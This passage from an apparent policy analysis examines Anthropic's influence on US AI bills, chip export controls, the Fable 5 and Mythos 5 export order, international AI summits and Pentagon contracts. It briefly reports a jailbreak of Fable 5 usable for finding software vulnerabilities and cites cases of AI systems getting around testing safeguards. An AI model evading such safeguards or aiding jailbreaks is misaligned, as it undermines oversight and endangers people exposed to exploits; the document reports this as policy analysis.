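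The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, much as Altman proposed in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for some of the unintended harm their models did to others. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay given its supporters' worries about how fast models are improving.

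The SAFE AI Act is the best case for Anthropic's influence on federal policy in 2026. Amodei had been publicly calling for the industry to pace its development since before the leak, and had already promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 30 November he published five principles for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They include those two ideas and a waiting period to slow the cycle in which AI improves AI. The SAFE AI Act contains provisions similar to his ideas on pacing and evaluator access, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing.

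The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because the draft appeared within days of the November principles and its writers must have done most of the work earlier. OpenAI had also asked in September for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Correspondence between Anthropic and the three sponsors would help to show who suggested what. On preemption, Congress moved away from the text Anthropic had circulated and towards what Carson and other outside critics had demanded since June. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction, and Amodei now says federal rules should serve mainly as a floor.

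He is no longer sure that Anthropic will produce the new text that Cimino promised. He wrote that an informal framework that members could draw on might work better, and that the company would support bills or seek to amend them depending on how well they fit its principles. He expects to be deeply involved. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post on the blog of the conservative magazine National Review, reports that his proposals have been coolly received outside Anthropic.

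Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

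## Export controls on chips and on models

The US government limits which AI chips companies may sell to China, and it has changed those limits almost every year since 2022. Anthropic has publicly asked for tighter limits, while Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI companies use, has asked for looser ones. They disagreed openly over several decisions with known dates, so it is fairly easy to see whose requests the government followed. In June 2026, the government also used its export powers against two of Anthropic's models.

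### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on chips in October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send China chips above a set performance level, or the machines for making such chips. The department's default was to refuse. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan, because factories there depend on American technology.

Since 2023 the department has scored chips mainly by their "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of 148 × 16, or about 2,400. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and fast memory matters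 a great deal for running a finished model. Chinese buyers could therefore legally get a chip that was weak for training models but good for running them.

Chinese companies can also get round the limits by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in other countries' data centres. Enforcement has been limited. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

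### Are they a safety measure?

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are also much easier to count than ideas. Supporters of export controls think fewer chips in China would mean fewer developers at the frontier and a longer American lead, which careful companies could use for testing or a pause.

In his June essay, Amodei's argument is mainly about military and political power. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny both to their adversaries. He calls the existing export controls a major contributor to America's lead.

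A lead makes AI safer only if the country that has it slows down. If American companies use the extra time to build faster, export controls change who is ahead without making anyone more careful. They could also make the race worse, because a government that believes its rival is shutting it out of a decisive technology has more reason to hurry and less reason to negotiate limits. Beijing has already condemned the latest American proposals as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

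In ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Huang argues that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push them to build their own and give an opening to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. He is probably right that bans bring Huawei customers. But China adopted a plan for chip independence in 2015, long before the controls, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after the US had allowed the sales. That opposition makes it hard to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

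The safety value of chip controls is therefore less certain than that of incident reporting, for example. Someone who thinks the controls speed up the AI race should count any success Anthropic had in promoting them as a harm.

### The diffusion rule and the H20

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip export controls to most of the world. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and other countries faced caps. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable closed models.

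Nvidia called the rule an overreach and wanted it withdrawn. Google told the White House in March that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move more countries into the top one. Anthropic supported the rule in a statement on 30 April and suggested changes, including more chips for middle-tier countries with secure data centres, a lower limit on purchases without a licence, and more money for enforcement. Two weeks later, the Trump administration withdrew the rule, just before companies had to start complying.

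Anthropic's statement also mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". In December 2026, Huang told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that his company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Anthropic was right that smuggling was a problem, but this did not save the diffusion rule.

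Anthropic briefly got the restriction it wanted on Nvidia's H20 chip. It asked the White House for it in March 2025, and in April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. But the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China had asked for the same restriction in January. In July, after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. Trump later agreed to let the sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. Anthropic objected publicly, as did 20 national security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

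OpenAI and Google said much less about the H20. Sam Altman told reporters that August that he doubted export controls alone would work, since China could build its own factories or find other workarounds.

### The H200 and the first chip bill

The next dispute was over the GAIN AI Act, a measure in the Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill. It would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Its main sponsors were Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Anthropic and Microsoft supported it, but Congress dropped it that December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, and that Banks later accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists.

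The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 matches the H100's computing performance, has faster memory, and scores more than six times as high as the H20. Formal approval followed in January 2026, on conditions that included an adequate supply for American buyers. Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but he had no visible effect on it.

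### The chip provisions in the defence bill

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal, relying partly on Bloomberg, gives the fullest account of them:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop companies from selling China chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address the renting of chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
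- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, such as those from ASML in the Netherlands, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

Amodei called MATCH and OVERWATCH "a good first step" in his June essay. A month later, Banks got OVERWATCH into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). This timing doesn't establish that Anthropic made the difference. A House committee had already approved a version of OVERWATCH in January and the Chip Security Act in March, and Banks had been working on chip limits since at least the previous year.

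Nvidia kept fighting the provisions, and in September *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing agreement on limiting chip exports, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia later said it would support efforts by Congress to set limits (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

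Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he first signalled his support on 3 December, the day Huang testified before his committee. The scandal probably helped to persuade the last holdouts, but it can't explain why OVERWATCH was in the Senate's bill in July.

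The package still falls short of what Anthropic wants. Amodei says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment at all, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Under OVERWATCH, the administration could still license the H200 unless Congress intervened, and negotiators softened MATCH to let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission.

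The tracking rules may also be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require security measures. Inspections were only one option, and the text called for "periodic" visits rather than surprise ones, so a buyer could move illicit chips before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but her point about surprise is sound. She also assumes that the semiconductor industry got the deadlines lengthened from an earlier version, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the drafts alone.

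| Decision | Anthropic's position | Nvidia's position | Result | Others on Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, May 2025 | Keep and adjust | Withdraw | Withdrawn | Biden officials who wrote it; OpenAI in part |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Restrict | Keep selling | Restricted for about three months | Leaders of the House China committee |
| H20 sales, July 2025 | Keep the restriction | Resume sales | Sales allowed | 20 security experts and former officials |
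| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Pass | Drop | Dropped | Banks, Warren and Microsoft |
| H200 sales, January 2026 | Refuse | Allow | Allowed case by case | Warren and other members of Congress |
| Three chip bills, December 2026 | Pass at least two as a first step | Soften or remove, then accept some limits | In the defence package, not yet law | Banks, Warren and, late on, Scott |

### Who was heard

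Until the summer of 2026, policymakers listened to Nvidia far more than to Anthropic. Nvidia got what it wanted in four of the first five disputes, and its one defeat lasted about three months. It kept its access to the White House even in disgrace. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called Huang twice during the 11 days Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Two days before the Senate hearing, Trump backed Huang again and played down the proposed limits on Blackwell chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*).

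Nvidia had somewhat less influence than its wins suggest. Trump officials linked the H20 sales to trade talks with China, so they might have allowed the sales regardless of what Huang said. Withdrawing a Biden rule was also easy for this administration. The same caution applies to Anthropic, whose requests mostly matched what security hawks in both parties already wanted.

The results count against the strong version of the seat-at-the-table argument. Nvidia has been the most influential company on chip policy, and its influence came from selling chips rather than from building one of the most capable models. Officials wrote the original 2022 controls before ChatGPT or any Anthropic product had been released. The results don't support the weak version much better, because having a frontier model seems to have mattered less than Nvidia's size and Huang's relationship with the president.

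A defender could say that Anthropic's contribution was slower and less visible. As an American AI company that wanted the controls, Anthropic made it harder for Nvidia to speak for the whole industry. It could also explain why a chip like the H20 mattered for newer training methods, in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results. Both are valuable, but members of Congress had asked for the H20 restriction before Anthropic did, and Microsoft could also oppose Nvidia on the GAIN AI Act.

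The company and its outside allies are also hard to separate. Amodei thanks several policy experts for commenting on drafts of his essay, including Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington security think tank and sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Some influence may run through such people in both directions, and a search for who asked first would miss it.

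### Does Anthropic's commercial interest discount its advice?

Anthropic gains if the Chinese companies selling cheaper alternatives to Claude have fewer chips. It also buys enormous numbers of chips itself, and fewer foreign buyers would leave more for American companies. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority by law.

There is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says. In September 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, and gave up the revenue. Amodei also risked antagonizing an investor and supplier when he made his North Korea comparison, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia's interest is at least as obvious as Anthropic's, since Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

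Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by two scholars in Shanghai, treats Amodei's support for export controls partly as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. That doesn't fit chips very well, because the president had approved the H200 sales Amodei was attacking. Their broader point, that the company's proposals overlap with its market position, is fair. (The scholars work in the country that the controls target, so readers may want to discount them a little too.)

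If Anthropic would recommend chip controls whether or not they made the world safer, its recommendation is almost no evidence that they do, even if the company is sincere. Officials should look at the facts Anthropic supplies, which others can check, and at the conclusions of people without a stake. Many such people agree with Anthropic about chips, which makes its advice more believable but also means officials have less need of Anthropic.

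### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group of users. According to Fudan University, the order came one day after Amodei published his essay, which asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

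Officials worried that people might be able to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, and use the model for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the government's response the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly targeted chips and computing equipment, and the diffusion rule's limits on model weights never took effect.

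The order also applied inside the United States. Under export law, letting a foreign national use controlled technology in the country can count as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

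Anthropic complied with the order immediately but publicly disagreed with it. *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* reported that the company called the order a misunderstanding and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

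Before the order, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios reports in *Anthropic's lonely island* that the government imposed the controls because Anthropic refused to accept officials' view of how severe the flaw was.

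In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June, after a review of the security concerns, it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts to exploit the model (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Anthropic also promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to assign staff to the government's concerns. It would develop a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

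### When the government and the developer disagree

Officials contacted Anthropic before the order, heard its objections and negotiated with it afterwards. This access did not prevent the order, but it probably helped end it quickly, since 18 days is very fast for a dispute over export controls. A company that officials did not know, or that had fewer technical staff to send, might have waited months.

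It is unclear from the public accounts whether the government or Anthropic was right about the flaw. The new classifier is some evidence that there was something to fix, but Anthropic might have added it simply to get its models back. If the government was right, a safety-focused developer misjudged a danger in its own product and used its access to the government to argue against acting on it. If Anthropic was right, it could not prevent a worldwide shutdown based on a mistake, despite its expertise and access. Neither case supports the argument that governments need such a company at the frontier to tell them about risks.

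Anthropic's objection to the Commerce order was not necessarily hypocritical. The blocking power it had proposed would have required an independent assessment and protections against political favouritism, and the order seems to have had neither. But Anthropic also disputed how serious the danger was. A company with no interest in safety would have said the same, so an official needs someone outside the company to check that claim.

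The episode produced one clear gain for safety, the promise of government testing before release. Here the government put pressure on the company, which had strong reasons to settle. Bove notes that the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and that a government able to switch off its models could get in the way of its planned share sale. A company in that position may hesitate to contradict officials again. On chips, at least, Anthropic continued to publicly oppose sales to China that the president supported. Later that summer it was the only frontier developer that refused to sign a letter led by Huang on open-weight models.

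Politics may also partly explain why the administration treated the two companies differently. During those 18 days, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could not legally use Fable 5, while Nvidia still had approval to sell H200 chips to China. The government may have had good reasons for both decisions, but it is hard to explain them by a single judgement about the danger of advanced AI in foreign hands.

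## International summits and declarations

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly invited the heads of AI companies to discuss the dangers of AI with presidents, ministers and scientists. None of these meetings has produced binding law. States sign declarations and companies make voluntary commitments, so a developer's influence would show in those texts or in what people did afterwards.

| Meeting | Who took part | Who drafted the text | What companies promised | What states promised | What followed |
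|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China; the EU; leading developers; scientists | Britain, with other governments | To let some governments test models before release | To cooperate on frontier risks and support a scientific report | Testing began slowly; scientists wrote the report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments, developers and scientists; South Korea and Britain hosted | The hosts, in agreement with the companies | To publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds by February 2025 | To propose shared risk thresholds by the next summit | Most companies published; the states agreed no thresholds |
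| Paris, February 2025 | Around 100 countries and the same large developers | France, with India as co-chair | No new joint safety commitment | To make AI inclusive and sustainable | The US and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments and the heads of the large developers | India | To share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages | To spread AI's benefits more widely | The Paris Call does not cite it |
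| Evian, 2026 | G7 leaders and AI executives | France held the G7 presidency | None that the Paris Call cites | None that the Paris Call cites | The Paris Call cites the meeting as groundwork |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | About 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video | France published it; the text names no drafters | To disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms and support some outside testing | To develop common evaluation methods and protect whistleblowers | More states signed within two weeks |

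### How the summits began

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023. Two weeks earlier he had met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street, so the companies probably helped to put catastrophic risk on his agenda. But he was also hearing the same warning from people who were not selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists then signed a statement, organised by a nonprofit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three companies signed it too.

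The developers' main contribution at Bletchley was a promise to give government testers access to their models. A government can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Politico reported the following April that most of the companies had yet to give Britain's new safety institute that access. Later in 2024, British and American government testers did examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

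### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments reached much further than any American law. Four more companies signed later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

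Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what the company would do if it failed. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

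The companies also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, make someone inside the company responsible, and explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company chose its own thresholds. Governments could offer their views but could not reject a threshold as too high.

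METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the first sixteen signatories. So ten of the original sixteen had published a framework. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. xAI met the deadline only with a draft.

The deadline seems to have mattered, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their policies in the last week or so before the Paris summit. Anthropic's policy had been public for 17 months by then, so the governments' deadline appears to have influenced Meta more than its rival's example did.

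The governments did need something to ask for, though, and the commitments roughly describe what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. Anthropic was first, but OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have served as the example instead.

It is harder to say whether the companies kept the promises in their frameworks. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. About 60 British parliamentarians then signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to settle the question.

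In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop, which raises a similar problem. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, but it lets each company set its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it never broke the agreement.

The governments did worse than the companies. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but that summit's statement contained none.

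### Why Paris moved away from safety

The February 2025 summit differed from the first two even though Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all attended, which suggests that the presence of developers does not set the agenda. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did not address national security enough. Amodei publicly called the summit a "missed opportunity".

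The most likely explanation is that the governments wanted something different. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and had already revoked Biden's AI order. France had a national champion in Mistral AI and wanted data centres. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, which made many governments more afraid of falling behind than of moving too fast. Some developers also stood to gain from a summit about investment, so the industry was not united in pressing for safety. Anthropic, at least, had access to the summit but did not influence its outcome.

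India set its own priorities the following year. It wanted AI to reach more people, and the companies' promises in New Delhi about usage data and more languages fitted that aim. The testing commitments at Bletchley had also matched what the host wanted. Hosts mostly chose what to ask of the companies, which could agree or refuse.

Macron then returned to safety in November 2026. The host and many of the companies were the same, but the models were far more capable and people had seen them misbehave. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway led that September, cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. Such incidents probably did more to bring safety back onto the agenda than anything the executives said in 2025.

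### The Paris Call

About 50 people joined Macron's meeting on 9 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part by video. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) contains the first list of signatories. Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as did four civil society groups, including LawZero, Bengio's research organisation.

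Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) requires a lot of its signatories in some areas and very little in others. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. That goes beyond the Seoul commitments and covers the period before release, when outsiders can see least.

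The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing could say it already complies.

States promise secure channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. All the signatories agree to work on a common framework for evaluations, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. They also commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This is the strongest commitment in the declaration, but it has no effect in a country whose authorities haven't set or recognised any.

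CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. It also sets no deadlines, so there is no date on which a signatory of the Paris Call will clearly have failed. In this respect it is a step back from Seoul, where anyone could check on 10 February 2025 which companies had published.

The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign on 10 November, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the Paris meeting. Their absence weakens one defence of soft wording, that it attracts more signatures. Google and Meta can't object to voluntary promises in general, because both had signed the Seoul commitments and, six weeks before the Paris meeting, the White House Accord.

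The Dutch government's version of the list, published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. That was three times as many states as on the first day and one more company.

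The versions also differ by a word. The French text, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text doesn't. The difference may be a clerical slip. If it was a late change, the emails about it would show who wanted verification in the declaration and who didn't, which the list of signatories doesn't show.

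### What states asked for without the companies

The Finnish and Norwegian call is the best comparison, because states issued it without company signatures. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

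Canada, Finland and Norway signed both documents. In September they asked for mandatory testing, and in November they signed alongside companies that promised testing "where appropriate". The companies' presence may have softened the second text. It is also possible that Macron never sought anything mandatory, since a declaration can't impose a legal duty on a company. Few of the 32 states have a frontier developer that the rules would bind, which makes mandatory testing easier for most of them to demand.

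Anthropic may have influenced the September call from outside. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, writes that the call echoes the company's proposal for a global AI body. But OpenAI's leaders had suggested an international agency for powerful AI in May 2023, and academics had raised the idea before them, so we can't tell from the resemblance where the states got the idea. The US, where Anthropic is based, did not sign.

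At these meetings, only developers could offer early access to their models and promises about their own conduct. Governments could sign declarations, set up safety institutes and commission a scientific report led by Bengio without any company's permission. They could also have required access by law, though no government had such a law ready at Bletchley.

The seat-at-the-table argument has to show that a safety-minded developer gave something that the others would have refused. OpenAI made the same commitments as Anthropic at Bletchley, at Seoul and in the Paris Call, so without Anthropic each text would have had one fewer name. OpenAI may have signed partly to avoid looking worse than its rival, which would support the argument, but Google and Meta were under the same pressure in November 2026 and stayed out.

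### Who will be in the next talks

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when those systems go wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public must be able to trust that AI does good.

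Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham phoned Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November to ask what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were, and what governments should do. He planned to call Altman too. This is excellent access, but it came late, since *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described the plan by 22 September. The calls could still affect what goes into the compact.

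Burnham relied on a letter from the institute when he explained the danger to Parliament two days later. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Government scientists can therefore issue the kind of warning that Anthropic once expected to issue, though they still depend partly on companies for access to the models they test.

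The US and China both belong to the G20, so both will take part in the talks this time. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can hold up a deal. Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, it could end up with neither. The G20 leaders don't meet under Burnham until November 2027, and he has admitted that the world can't wait that long.

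The United Nations wants to include all countries in managing AI risks. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would cover testing, transparency and safety standards. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to see it through.

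Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI. These countries have no frontier developers, but they have customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that her government should buy a model only if it can cut the model off in an emergency. Macron suggested making market access conditional on companies accepting the Paris Call's principles. If enough countries set such conditions together, they could pressure Google and Meta in a way that Anthropic's example and Macron's invitation have not.

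Companies will be consulted in both sets of talks, but they disagree about whether to slow AI development, so a host who invites the industry for its expertise will have to invite both sides. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

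## Military and intelligence contracts

Frontier developers also sell to governments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all won contracts with the US military, and a defender of the seat-at-the-table argument could expect such contracts to give a careful company a say in how the government uses AI. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and two courts have since reached opposite conclusions on whether that was legal.

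### How a supplier might gain a voice

A company that does classified work can get security clearances for its staff, who can then attend meetings and read documents closed to most outsiders. It can give officials classified briefings on a new model and hear how they plan to use it. It can also write limits into its terms of use.

Plenty of people without a frontier model have access through clearances and briefings, including retired officers and scientists at government laboratories. But only the owner of a model can set its terms of use, which take effect as soon as both sides sign, without a vote in Congress. If the military comes to rely on a model, its developer might be able to insist on limits that no legislature has considered.

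### The contracts

In November 2024, Anthropic announced an arrangement with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data analysis company that has long worked for the military. The arrangement let US defence and intelligence agencies use Claude inside Palantir's software for classified work. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and xAI each got one worth up to the same amount in July.

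The fullest public account of Anthropic's military work is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency had also cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting.

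Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

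The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years without calling them a security risk. This is some evidence that a supplier can set rules for the military, though the rules may have been easy to accept while nobody there wanted to do anything the terms prohibited.

### Anthropic's two refusals

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

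Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for how AI could be used in surveillance. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI model might be able to turn records on millions of people into individual profiles, which no team of analysts could do.

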